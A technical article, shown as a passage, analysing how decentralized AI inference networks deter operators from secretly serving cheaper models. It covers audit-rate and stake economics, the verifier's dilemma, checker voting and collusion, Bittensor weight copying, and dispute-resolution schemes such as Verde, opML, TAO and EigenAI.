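The low overhead depends on a penalty 125 times the fee. It also depends on the model's assumptions that honest results match and that a dishonest result never matches an independent checker's. Zhang and Wang propose making honest results match by using a shared random seed, fixed-point arithmetic and software that computes decimals identically on every machine. The 0.735% does not include the extra computing time such software needs. In Chu and colleagues' tests, forcing a fixed order of additions alone more than doubled the running time.

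Without such measures, comparing digests would fail, because two honest 500-token replies would differ about 91% of the time in the earlier Llama example. With an audit rate of 0.735%, about one request in 150 would go to a vote. If 1,000 nodes each re-ran the model before voting, the network would do nearly seven extra runs for every request it served. Customers' prompts would also become public, and customers would have an incentive to provoke mismatches, because a third of the penalty is about 42 times the fee.

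A network can instead accept results that agree within a tolerance, using the fingerprints and token tests that Karvonen and others developed. Audits would then miss some cheating, but with a detection rate of 80%, the required audit rate in Zhang and Wang's example rises from 0.735% to 0.92%, which is still low. False alarms are a more serious problem, because each one would cost an honest operator 125 times the fee.

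Another assumption is that nobody can predict or control the random selection. If an operator can recognise nine out of ten checks and behave honestly for those, an audit rate of 1% is only as effective as one of 0.1%, and the stake in the earlier example must rise from $0.49 to $4.99. Hyperbolic suggests using a blockchain to select which results to check.

Using a blockchain to select which jobs to check prevents one party from changing the selection, but blockchain data are public, so operators could see which jobs were selected. Crynux's *Verifiable Secret Sampling* describes a network that tries to hide the selection from operators while proving that it was fair. It uses a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number with proof that nobody chose it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Lin and Zhang's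 design needs less secrecy because it selects the jobs to check only after the operator has signed the result.

The model also treats r as fixed, although one person can create many keys. If every node is equally likely to be chosen as a checker, an operator could raise r cheaply by registering more nodes, unless each one needs its own deposit. Choosing checkers in proportion to their stakes makes r depend on the amount staked instead of the number of nodes.

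Deterrence also requires operators to be rational and know the odds of being caught. An operator with a faulty driver doesn't weigh q against S, and a large penalty won't make it notice the fault sooner. Someone who wants to damage the network may accept the loss.

Finally, the deposit must keep its value. Many networks take deposits in their own tokens, whose prices can fall quickly, while what operators save on rent and electricity by cheating stays roughly the same in dollars. If a $0.50 stake lost half its value, the required audit rate in the first example would rise from just under 1% to about 1.9%. Withheld pay in the same token would lose value too. A network could take deposits in a currency tied to the dollar or raise the audit rate automatically when its token falls. Hyperbolic instead integrated Proof of Sampling with EigenLayer, which lets deposits on the Ethereum blockchain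 secure additional services. This reduces dependence on a small network's token, but if one deposit backs several services, an operator who cheats on all of them can lose it only once.

### What remains at Hyperbolic

Hyperbolic's description of its product differs from the 2024 protocol. The system checks new operators more often than those with good records, and also takes each operator's stake into account. It repeats the selected work on "trusted validator nodes" instead of machines chosen at random from the whole network. This makes collusion less likely, but customers have to trust whoever picks those nodes. The description doesn't include audit rates, stake sizes or the number of operators penalized.

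Checking established operators less often saves money, but it also lets an operator build a good record and then cheat. If the audit rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the minimum stake in the first example rises from $0.09 to $0.99. The deposit or pending pay should therefore grow as the audit rate falls.

Hyperbolic's business has since moved towards renting out data-centre capacity. In October 2026, it announced $30 million in funding for a platform where AI teams can use, resell and manage GPU capacity. Hyperbolic works with about 30 specialised cloud companies, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026). Its Forge software, launched in June, sets up, secures and monitors suppliers' machines. PVP's *Hyperbolic Launches Forge, an Infrastructure Layer for Reliable GPU Provisioning* (2026), an investor's account, doesn't mention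 sampling.

Hyperbolic may still use Proof of Sampling. Its documentation still lists inference alongside GPU rental, and an older funding announcement, still online in June 2026, says the protocol is "designed to help verify" computing resources and model outputs. Customers who rent a whole GPU usually install the model themselves, so they have less need to check which model answered. Customers of Hyperbolic's inference service still need that check. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the service was further from the reference than Groq's, although that does not prove cheating.

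### Gains from outside the market

All these calculations assume that a cheating operator gains only what it saves on the job. If it tampers with an answer for an outside gain G, the condition for deterrence becomes

qd(R + S) > G

Suppose an operator can redirect a $500 payment by changing an account number. At an audit rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, the stake must be about $62,500 to deter this. If the check averages over the whole reply and detects such a small edit only 5% of the time, the stake must be $1 million. Even if the network audited every request, a detection rate of 80% would require a stake of about $625 for this request alone.

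Zhang and Wang's general condition can include such gains through U₁ and U₂, but their spML example omits them. With a fee of $0.010, the penalty in that example would be $1.25. If both gains were $500 and the audit rate stayed the same, the penalty would rise to about $75,000.

Withheld pay cannot replace deposits of that size, because it accumulates too slowly. At the earnings that Lin and Zhang estimate for BeeNet, an operator whose card produces 400 tokens a second day and night would have only about $13.50 pending after a week. The operator can also read each request and tamper only with the most valuable ones, while the network usually doesn't know what a request is worth to a thief. Checking long jobs more often would not solve this, because a command that transfers $500 may be only 20 tokens long.

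For payments and other risky actions, customers can ask a second operator for the same command and act only if the two agree. If the operators are independent, this prevents the loss instead of punishing the cheating afterwards. It does not stop an operator who runs the promised model correctly but copies a password from the prompt. No stake is large enough to deter that theft, because the reply is genuine and d is therefore zero.

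## Keeping the checkers honest

A high audit rate deters nobody if the checkers skip the work. Checkers pay for their own computing, so one who reports "pass" without looking saves money. Proof of Sampling makes this difficult because its checker has to produce an answer without seeing the operator's. The cheaper methods lack this protection because they give the checker the finished reply to run through the model once, and the checker only has to send back a verdict.

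In the earlier example, the fee was $0.010, cheating saved $0.004, and an exposed cheat lost the fee and a $0.49 stake. Suppose a check costs the checker $0.002 and never errs, and a checker who exposes a cheat receives the stake. Compared with honest work that nobody checks, the two parties gain or lose these amounts:

| | Operator is honest | Operator cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Checker re-runs the reply | Checker −$0.002, operator $0 | Checker +$0.488, operator −$0.496 |
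| Checker passes it unseen | Checker $0, operator $0 | Checker $0, operator +$0.004 |

If operators are honest, checkers do better by approving every reply without checking it. Operators then gain by cheating, and once enough of them cheat, checking becomes profitable again. In this example, the equilibrium is for operators to cheat on about 0.4% of requests and for checkers to re-run about 0.8% of the replies they receive. Doubling the bounty would halve the cheating, but no bounty would end it, because checkers would stop checking once cheating became rare enough.

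This is the verifier's dilemma, which goes back to a 2015 paper on Ethereum by Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and two colleagues, according to Truebit, the company Teutsch founded. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove that no system of rewards and penalties can make consistent honesty the best choice for both sides at once if three conditions hold: checking costs something, checkers report only "pass" or "fail", and honest work always passes.

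Adding checkers may not help, since each then has more reason to leave the work to the others. In the model in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023), the chance of failure is lowest with the smallest workable number of checkers.

### Paying for checks and planting errors

The simplest remedy, a fixed fee for every check, would not remove the checker's incentive to skip the work. A fee of $0.003 would cover the checker's costs, but it would add $0.003 to all four of the checker's results in the table, so passing honest work without checking it would still earn $0.002 more than checking it.

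Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, reject this remedy for Truebit, a system that runs large computations for programs on Ethereum. They also reject paying only for errors found, because checkers who expect no errors won't look for them. Instead, they require the operator to submit a wrong answer in about one task in a thousand, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot. At that rate, a jackpot must pay a checker at least $2 to cover checks that cost $0.002 each.

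No central party needs to know where the errors are. The operator publishes digests of a correct and an incorrect answer. A random number from the next Ethereum block, combined with a secret number the operator committed to earlier, then determines which answer the operator must put forward. Checkers learn which one it was only after the deadline for objections. The customer still gets the correct answer, because the operator must reveal that one too.

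A checker could cheat by claiming the jackpot under many names. To prevent this, Truebit halves the payment to each claimant for every additional claim. If six checkers claimed the jackpot for a task, each would receive 1/32 of it, so the jackpot would have to be $64 to pay each of them $2.

But the halving rule lets an attacker claim a planted error a hundred times and leave honest checkers with almost nothing. If they then quit, the attacker can submit a false result unopposed. Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers choose tasks at random. With an average of five honest checkers per task, at least one would examine a given false result more than 99% of the time.

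Others soon found more weaknesses. An operator could announce early that a task contained no planted error, so that checkers would ignore it. When the system did require an error, the operator could prepare two wrong answers, because nobody had a reason to check the second. Teutsch and Reitwießner added rules against both.

They estimate that all this costs 5 to 50 times as much as the task itself. For a request that costs $0.008 to serve, that would be $0.04 to $0.40, far more than the one-cent fee. If the network sent only 1% of requests through this process, the average cost would fall to $0.0004 to $0.004 per request, still up to 40% of the fee.

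In an inference market, planted errors also have to resemble real cheating. If they all came from a much smaller model, a checker could save money by using a 4-bit copy of the promised model and still find them. That checker might then pass operators who serve the same 4-bit copy. Planting replies from 4-bit copies would prevent this, although honest checkers would miss some of them because of numerical noise.

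### Making checkers show their work

Auditing checkers by repeating some of their checks achieves little if they return only a verdict. When most operators are honest, a checker that reports "pass" without running the model is nearly always correct, so the second check rarely finds anything wrong. The network needs checkers to return evidence that they could get only by running the model.

The protocol also has to stop checkers from copying each other's evidence. In a commit-reveal scheme, each checker first publishes a hash of its report combined with a long random number, then reveals the report and the number after the deadline. Without the random number, anyone could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched the published hash.

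A checker who always reports "pass" doesn't need to copy anyone, so the commitment must cover the evidence as well as the verdict. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing planted errors with such evidence. Each party records the state of the computation at every step, mixes in its own secret, and publishes one digest of the whole record. It must then reveal a randomly chosen step. Two parties could still share the work, but one would have to give the other the full record instead of a short result.

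*opML* (2024) instead fines randomly selected checkers who cannot prove that they know a task's result. If a checker is selected for one task in a thousand, a fine above $2 makes a $0.002 check worthwhile, and the network pays no jackpots. But this test requires every honest machine to produce identical results, which machines running language models don't normally do.

Zhao and colleagues allow for noisy results. They pay checkers according to how their reports compare with one another, and plant recognizable items, called flags, so that "pass" is not always the right report. They prove that payments can be set so that a checker can expect a profit only by doing the work and reporting honestly. Setting these payments doesn't require knowing the truth about any particular job, but it does require knowing how often flags appear and an upper limit on how often operators cheat. The basic result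 also assumes that the other checkers are honest, although the design can tolerate some dishonest ones.

### VeriLLM

*VeriLLM* applies several of these ideas to language models. A scheduler uses a verifiable random function to choose one operator and several checkers from a group of machines running the same model, or the same section of a model that is too large for one machine. The process then has five steps:

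1. The operator generates the reply and signs a digest of the model's internal values.
2. Each checker runs the finished text through the model and publishes a digest of its own internal values for the last token.
3. The scheduler sends the operator's values to the checkers, who compare them with their own and commit to a verdict.
4. A random draw selects some positions in the list of values. The checkers reveal their verdicts and their own values at those positions.
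5. The majority verdict decides whether the network accepts the reply.

A checker who passed the reply must have values that match the operator's, within a tolerance for numerical noise. If most checkers rejected it, their values must match one another's within that tolerance. A lazy checker who makes up values has to commit to them before seeing the real ones. If half of the made-up values fell outside the tolerance, ten random positions would all match only 0.1% of the time. An operator could still defeat this step by secretly sending its values to a friendly checker.

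The same machines take turns as operators and checkers, which gives the network more checkers and keeps the cards busy. The design also aims to hide from a machine which job it is doing, so that it cannot do careless work only when checking. It is doubtful that this works, because the prototype uses separate addresses for the two jobs, "infer" and "verify". Even with a single address, a machine could detect whether it had to write new text or process text that another machine had finished.

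*VeriLLM* puts the cost of a check at about 1% of inference. In its measurements, a check took 0.78% to 3.5% of the time a request takes, but elapsed time is a poor measure of how much other work a busy server gives up to run the check. If a check costs 20% to 33% as much as generating the reply, as Karvonen and colleagues' estimate implies, a panel of five would at least double the cost of a request. A network would then have to limit panels to a sample of requests.

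*VeriLLM*'s chosen thresholds detected 99.85% of attacks in its tests, with a false alarm rate of 1.9%. If checkers made these errors independently, two out of three would wrongly reject honest work only about 0.1% of the time. But an operator with an unusual graphics card could trigger the same false alarm in all three checkers.

The paper describes honest voting as the only equilibrium, but the proof in its appendix doesn't show that the rewards make checkers honest, because it assumes that each checker is honest with a fixed probability a little above one-half and that honest checkers always do the work. The proof also assumes that honest results nearly always fall close together and that dishonest results almost never fall near them.

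Under these assumptions, the proof shows when a rejected operator will appeal to a second, larger panel. In the example payments, a rejected operator loses 2 units. A successful appeal turns this into a gain of 6, and a failed one into a loss of 10, so appealing is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds one-half. When most checkers are honest, only honest operators can expect those odds. By the paper's formula, the second panel needs about 231 checkers to be right 99% of the time if 60% of checkers are honest, or 15 if 90% are.

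The example payments cover only appeals by rejected operators. If a dishonest panel accepts a false reply, the operator has no reason to appeal, and any checker who objected loses 2 units. The protocol lets checkers request a second panel, but the example includes no reward for doing so. A single honest checker could instead submit a cryptographic proof of the error, but the paper calls such proofs impractical for models of this size.

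Rewarding agreement can also penalize honest checkers. If most machines in a group ran the same 4-bit copy of the model, their values would agree, and a checker running the full-precision model would lose money.

### How an attacker captures a panel

Even if most checkers in a network are honest, a random panel may contain a dishonest majority. If an attacker controls a share p of the checkers in a large network, the chance that it holds most of the k seats on a panel is

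P = Σ C(k, t) × pᵗ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵗ

where the sum covers every t greater than k/2, and C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t seats out of k. This gives:

| Attacker's share of checkers | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 10% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

*VeriLLM* gives the exact formula for small networks, where choosing one panel member changes the pool for the next. If 20 of 100 machines are dishonest, a panel of five has a dishonest majority 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% if each member were drawn independently.

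Larger panels help greatly against an attacker with 10% of the checkers, but much less against one with 40%. An attacker can increase its share by creating more identities, each with its own key. Suppose it has 100 keys in a network with 900 honest ones, and the network chooses keys at random. Adding 286 keys would raise its share from 10% to 30% and its chance of capturing a panel of five from 0.9% to 16%. If each key requires a $50 deposit, the attacker would have to lock up another $14,300. But deposits do not prevent separate owners from colluding.

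If the operator must commit to its reply before the network draws the panel, a slightly larger stake makes up for an attacker occasionally controlling a majority of the checkers, as it does for single colluding checkers. But an attacker who knows the panel in advance can choose to cheat only when it controls a majority, and so run almost no risk. *VeriLLM*'s scheduler selects the operator and checkers together, before the reply exists, so an attacker could do this if the scheduler leaked the selection.

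A network can instead accept a reply only if the whole panel agrees. An attacker who controls 20% of the checkers would hold all five seats on a panel 0.03% of the time. But one dishonest checker could then block honest work, so the network would need a reliable way to settle objections.

### Voting on similarity and quality

In the Gaia network's proposed voting scheme, checkers compare operators' answers with one another, so they don't need to run the promised model. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average each operator's embeddings for a question. Two operators count as different if the distance between their averages is more than three times their combined normal variation.

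Yuan and colleagues tested this idea with Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model. They asked each model 20 factual questions, repeating each question 25 times. The average distance between any two models was at least 32 times the variation within a model. The method also distinguished two copies of the same Gemma model when one used reference documents about Paris and the other used documents about London.

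The tests didn't include a compressed copy of a model, which would be much harder to detect. The largest distance between models came from the question of who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. All three models almost certainly knew the answer, so the method was probably detecting differences in wording. A 4-bit copy would tend to use the same wording as the original, and an operator running another model might use a hidden instruction to imitate that wording.

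The vote also works only if most operators in the group are honest. If most ran the same substitute, the honest ones would be the outliers. Gaia's governing organisation would approve the checkers, which would make it harder to flood the vote with fake identities but would also require customers to trust that organisation.

Proof of Quality checks how good a reply is rather than which model produced it. Evaluators use small scoring models to rate each reply from 0 to 10, and the network combines their ratings. Operators earn more for high ratings and low costs, and evaluators earn more when their ratings are close to the combined one. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests this with five small language models and five evaluators on question answering and news summaries.

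The rewards favoured a cheap model with poor answers. When compared with reference answers, the replies of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, scored only 38% as high as those of Llama 3.2 3B, the highest earner. TinyLlama still earned 92% as much per reply because its low cost made up for most of the difference in quality.

One evaluator's ratings tended to fall as the quality of the answers rose. Using the median of all five ratings instead of the mean reduced that evaluator's influence and raised the correlation with measured quality from 0.58 to 0.75. Tian and colleagues then simulated attacks by 80% of the evaluators, with these effects on operators' average reward:

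| Attack | Change using the mean | Change using the median |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise to ratings | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Making large changes now and then | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Lowering every rating | −52.1% | −57.2% |
| Raising every rating | +39.3% | +44.9% |

The median could not stop coordinated attacks because four of the five evaluators were malicious and each reply went to three evaluators, so at least two of the three were always attackers. Trust scores that changed with each evaluator's record did no better than the plain mean, partly because the system raised an evaluator's score unless its rating was more than five points from the combined one. Nearly every evaluator's score could therefore rise to the maximum.

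Real networks may do worse than these simulations suggest. The evaluators rated replies by comparing them with reference answers, which a live market wouldn't have for customers' questions. The tests also left out evaluators who submit a typical rating without reading the reply, and attackers who create extra identities.

Even perfectly accurate ratings wouldn't show which model wrote the reply. An 8-bit copy of a model can score almost as well as the original, as it did in Cai and colleagues' benchmark tests, so a fair vote on quality would normally accept it. A customer who paid for a particular model needs evidence about the model itself, such as its internal values or output probabilities.

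### Copied scores on Bittensor

When a network pays checkers to agree, they can earn rewards by copying each other instead of testing. In Bittensor, validators score the miners on each subnet, and the network combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with larger stakes. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the combined result. Because the scores are public, a validator can skip the testing and submit the stake-weighted median of the other validators' scores.

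Bittensor acknowledges in *The Weight Copying Problem* that many large copiers have earned more per unit of stake than any single honest validator. Honest validators sometimes disagree with one another, while a copier can aim directly for the middle of their weights. Some newcomers copy because they can't test miners properly. According to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with small stakes, but those validators need good returns to attract more stake.

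Bittensor's main remedy is to hide new scores for a while, so that copiers can use only old ones. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the organisation behind the network, simulated this with about two days of real scores from 30 subnets and a copier that held 5% of the stake. With a long enough delay, the copier earned less than the median validator on 20 subnets. Five of those needed a delay of only 1.2 hours, while two needed 22.8 hours. On the other ten subnets, none of the tested delays was long enough.

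Copying remained worthwhile on all 30 subnets. A copier that gives up can hand its stake to an honest validator, which keeps 18% of the earnings as commission. Copying therefore stops being worthwhile only if it earns less than 82% of the median return, and its earnings never fell that low. Longer delays also make good new miners wait longer for recognition.

Bittensor's current system, described in *Commit Reveal*, encrypts validators' scores so that nobody, including the validator who submitted them, can read them before a set time. Earlier versions relied on validators to reveal their own scores, so a validator could wait to see the others' scores and then withhold its own if revealing them would reduce its earnings. The feature is off by default, but each subnet's owner can turn it on.

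Hiding scores keeps checkers from copying each other only if the scores change before they become public. Bittensor advises subnet owners to demand constant improvement from miners, but that doesn't suit a market that checks whether operators run the right model. If every operator is supposed to run the same model and most do, the correct score for most of them is always "pass", and a checker who copies old scores will still be right about them.

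Opentensor suggests that the network occasionally test validators with outputs whose true quality is already known. A validator who copies old scores would fail these tests. The penalty has to grow as the tests become rarer, as with *opML*'s fines. Opentensor left this idea for future work and did not include it in the simulation.

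## Settling a dispute by re-running one step

A panel's vote is reliable only if most of its members are honest, but refereed delegation needs just one honest participant. In this method, a referee with little computing power settles disagreements between operators doing the same task. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed it for ordinary computer programs, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI models.

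If two machines start from the same state and end with different results, then at some step they started in the same state and ended in different states. If honest machines always get identical results, at least one machine ran that step incorrectly. The referee only has to find that step and re-run it.

### A search over 1,024 steps

Suppose operators A and B each run a program of 1,024 steps and report different answers. Each has saved a digest of its machine's state after every step. Before the search starts, each commits to all its digests by publishing the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the operator hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any digest would change the root. To prove later that a digest was in the tree, the operator reveals it along with ten other hashes, so the referee can recompute the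 root.

The two operators agree on the starting state and disagree about the state after step 1,024. The referee asks both for their digests at the midpoint, step 512. If these match, the dispute must lie in the second half, and if they differ, there is a disputed step in the first half. Suppose B made an error at step 700:

| Round | Step compared | Digests | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
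| 1 | 512 | Match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Match | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Match | 700 |

The referee now asks for the data that step 700 uses, checks it against the digest for step 699, and runs the step. If the step multiplies 6 by 7, and A recorded 42 while B recorded 41, B loses. B cannot change its account halfway through, because every digest must fit the root B published at the start. It cannot stall either, because an operator who misses a deadline loses.

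Doubling the length of the program adds only one round, so a million steps take 20 rounds and a billion take 30.

### How Verde searches a model

Most of the *Verde* team works at Gensyn, a company building a network for machine learning on other people's hardware. They designed the system mainly for training, which adjusts a model's weights over many steps. One search finds the first training step where the operators' results differ, and a second finds the first operation within that step where they differ. For inference, the natural counterpart of a training step is the pass through the model that produces one token.

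In each round, Verde compares up to about 100 digests and picks out the first difference. Digests are short enough to send together, so this is quicker than halving the range each time. With 100 digests per round, two rounds cover 10,000 steps, while halving would take 14 rounds.

Operators save checkpoints of the model at intervals rather than after every step. In a dispute, they re-run only the disputed interval, saving more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat less than 6% of the job if they save 20 checkpoints at each level of spacing, and about 1% if they save 100. However, going from 20 to 100 increases the storage needed for an eight-billion-weight model from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

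The search within a step uses the model's graph, which shows the model's operations, such as matrix multiplications, and which operations use the results of others. For each operation, an operator records its type, its connections, and digests of its inputs and outputs. A Merkle tree of these records also serves as the checkpoint's digest, so an operator can't change its account between the search over steps and the search over operations.

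The referee opens the first record on which the operators differ. What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the operation or its connections differ, the referee looks them up in the agreed graph.
- If the inputs differ, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that the input came from the starting checkpoint, or checks the record of the earlier operation that produced it.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee obtains the input numbers and re-runs the operation.

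Suppose an operator secretly uses a 4-bit copy of the model. If it records the digest of the 4-bit weights, it can't prove that they belong to the promised model. If it instead records the digest of the promised weights, it loses when the referee repeats the multiplication with those weights and gets a different output.

The referee doesn't have to load the whole model. The largest operation in most language models can be split into multiplications that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

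### Making honest machines agree

Harmless rounding differences between cards would make this search fail, because it would stop at the first one and the referee could then rule against an honest operator. Verde's software library, RepOps, avoids this by making every card add numbers in the same order. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. RepOps computes different sums in parallel but adds the products within each sum one after another.

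This leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused. Compared with ordinary software on the same card, Arun and colleagues measured these increases in running time:

| Model | Card | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama 1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama 1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

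Two operators running Llama 8B this way would together use nearly four times as much computing time as one ordinary run. The overhead in a market would probably be higher, because the tests used 32-bit numbers for both versions, while most operators serve models at 16 bits or fewer, which is faster. The tested version of RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time, which rules out the largest models.

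Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* proposes avoiding the second full run by having the checker process the finished text in a single pass, as TOPLOC's checkers do. Because RepOps fixes the order of additions, that pass should produce exactly the same numbers as generating the tokens one by one.

### Verde in use

Gensyn has deployed Verde and RepOps in Judge, a service that uses AI models to evaluate answers and decide outcomes. *Introducing Judge* describes the service's first use, a game in which AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem while the game reveals evidence piece by piece. Early correct bets pay more. Judge then evaluates the evidence and settles the bets. Unlike most chat customers, losing bettors have a clear reason to check the decision.

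Judge's software also has to keep track of the model's graph. When it prepares a model for the GPU, it may split one operation in the original file into three, such as a matrix rearrangement, a multiplication and an addition. It labels all three with the number of the original operation. In a dispute, the referee can use these labels to trace each operation back to the agreed model.

*Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, explains that Gensyn has since packaged RepOps for more than 40 open models. Each run produces a reply and a receipt that records the model, prompt and settings, and anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the whole job and compare the results. Delphi, Gensyn's prediction market, uses this software. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that the creator of a market chooses a model whose weights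 cannot change afterwards, and that anyone can re-run the model's decision.

Delphi's users can check a decision without a search, because anyone who can run the model can easily repeat one reply. The search is more useful when the job is long, as in training, or when the referee lacks the computing power to run the model. Gensyn's accounts show that the software is in use, but they don't include the number of disputes or cheats caught, so they don't show how well the search works against real cheats.

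### Accepting a result unless someone objects

Verde gives each task to at least two operators. *opML* describes a method that uses less computation, in which one operator runs the task and the network accepts the result unless someone challenges it in time. The operator and challenger each put down a stake, and the loser of the dispute forfeits theirs.

The referee in *opML* is a program on Ethereum, where computation is extremely expensive. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of whole numbers would cost over 3 billion gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, far more than a block allows. So once the parties have found the disputed operation of the model, they translate it into instructions for a simple virtual processor and search those for the disputed instruction. Ethereum then runs only that instruction. If the model has 1,024 operations and the disputed one takes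 about a billion instructions, the two searches need 10 and 30 rounds.

Searching the graph first lets both sides use their GPUs for most of the work. It also means the whole model doesn't have to fit into the virtual processor, which has at most 4 gigabytes of memory. The seven-billion-weight Llama in the paper takes 26 gigabytes. To get identical results everywhere, opML uses the same measures as Proof of Sampling. One of them, fixed-point arithmetic, can slightly reduce the model's accuracy.

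*Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on a competing design, argues that opML is unsuitable for most applications because challengers typically have seven days to object. That seems too pessimistic for chat, because the customer can read the reply immediately. The waiting period only delays the operator's final payment, as BeeNet's seven-day window does.

If a challenge succeeds on the fifth day, the operator loses its stake and the customer may get a refund, but the customer has probably already used the answer. For chat, the threat of a dispute therefore mainly deters cheating. If a reply will trigger something irreversible, such as a payment, the customer has to wait until the challenge period ends or ask a second operator before acting.

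Someone also has to notice that the reply is wrong. A challenger needs the prompt to re-run the request, but publishing every prompt would expose customers' private data, a concern *opp/ai* (2024) raises about this approach. If prompts stay private, the customer may be the only person able to object, and most customers can't run the model. *Fortytwo* reports that a blockchain service based on opML has processed millions of requests without a successful attack, but if few people were checking, an attack could have succeeded unnoticed.

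### Disputes that allow for noise

*TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) avoids the overhead of exact agreement by allowing small differences. Operators use ordinary GPU software, and results stand unless someone challenges them. In a dispute, the challenger re-runs parts of the model's graph and looks for the first part whose output differs from the operator's by more than an agreed tolerance.

TAO uses two tolerances for each operation. One is the largest error that rounding could cause. If a computer adds n numbers one after another, then

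|computed sum − true sum| ≤ (n − 1)u / [1 − (n − 1)u] × Σ|xᵢ|

where u is the largest relative error from rounding once, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers, the limit is about 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. If the rounding errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and a limit of about 0.0015% holds at least 99.93% of the time.

Actual errors are usually much smaller than the theoretical limits. For the other tolerance, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on several kinds of GPU, recorded the largest differences between GPUs, and multiplied these by three for safety. For the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

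Once the search reaches a single operation, an operator whose output falls outside the theoretical limit loses automatically. If the output is within that limit, a committee re-runs the operation and votes on whether it meets the stricter tolerance. Settling these closer disputes correctly therefore requires an honest majority again, although each committee member runs only one operation and can use modest hardware.

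Yao and colleagues tested whether a cheating provider could exploit the tolerances. They added tiny errors throughout a model, trying to make it choose a different token while keeping every error within the tolerances. Up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the theoretical tolerances, which are based on random errors. None succeeded against the measured tolerances, even when the team tripled them. The system also raised no disputes in 1,000 honest runs, which suggests a false alarm rate below about 0.3%. But a new card or software version may produce larger differences, so someone has to measure those differences before operators can safely use it.

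TAO's settings slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3% in normal use. A dispute over one pass through the model took 13 rounds, and during the search the challenger did between half and all of the computation of a full pass.

The blockchain fees are a bigger problem for cheap requests. The dispute used about 2.2 million gas. At a billionth of an ether per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether, that would cost about $6.50, or 650 times the price of a one-cent request. A challenger who paid this and received half the penalty would lose money unless the penalty exceeded $13, even if cheating had saved the operator only $0.004.

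Recording a result that nobody disputes takes another 226,000 gas, or about $0.68, so a market for one-cent requests would have to record thousands of replies together under one Merkle root.

A chat reply also takes many passes, and a tolerated difference in one pass can change a token and everything after it. Yao and colleagues propose a fixed rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens, but two honest machines could still disagree about whether two tokens are close enough for the rule to apply. It would be simpler to accept the operator's token whenever it is within the tolerance and continue the check from there.

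### Exact results on one kind of card

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of exact agreement by requiring everyone who runs or checks a request to use the same GPU model, driver and software. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, every output matched exactly, while results from an A100 and an H100 never matched. The team also had to turn on the cards' error-correcting memory, because faulty memory had caused mismatches during testing.

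These restrictions increased response time by about 1.8%, compared with 98% for RepOps on Llama 8B. The speed test used batches of eight requests, so the slowdown could be different on a busier server. The approach suits data centres better than a market of varied gaming PCs, which would need a separate group of checkers for every type of graphics card.

EigenAI re-runs the whole request instead of searching for the disputed step. The operator publishes an encrypted copy of the request and reply, and anyone can demand a re-run before a deadline. The network then draws a committee, giving more weight to members with larger stakes. Each member re-runs the request on attested hardware, which receives the decryption key only after proving what software it has loaded. If fewer than two-thirds of the members reproduce the reply exactly, the operator loses its stake.

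Alves and colleagues argue that one honest re-run is enough to detect fraud. But the penalty depends on the committee's vote, and under the two-thirds rule, dishonest members with just over a third of the votes could convict an honest operator.

The encryption also makes fraud harder to notice, because outsiders can't read the requests and have to choose blindly which ones to challenge. They can ask a few random nodes for a cheaper "light audit", which carries no penalty. The encryption doesn't hide prompts from the operator, who has to process the text to run the model. The paper lists operators among the parties that never see the text, but it doesn't require them to use attested hardware.

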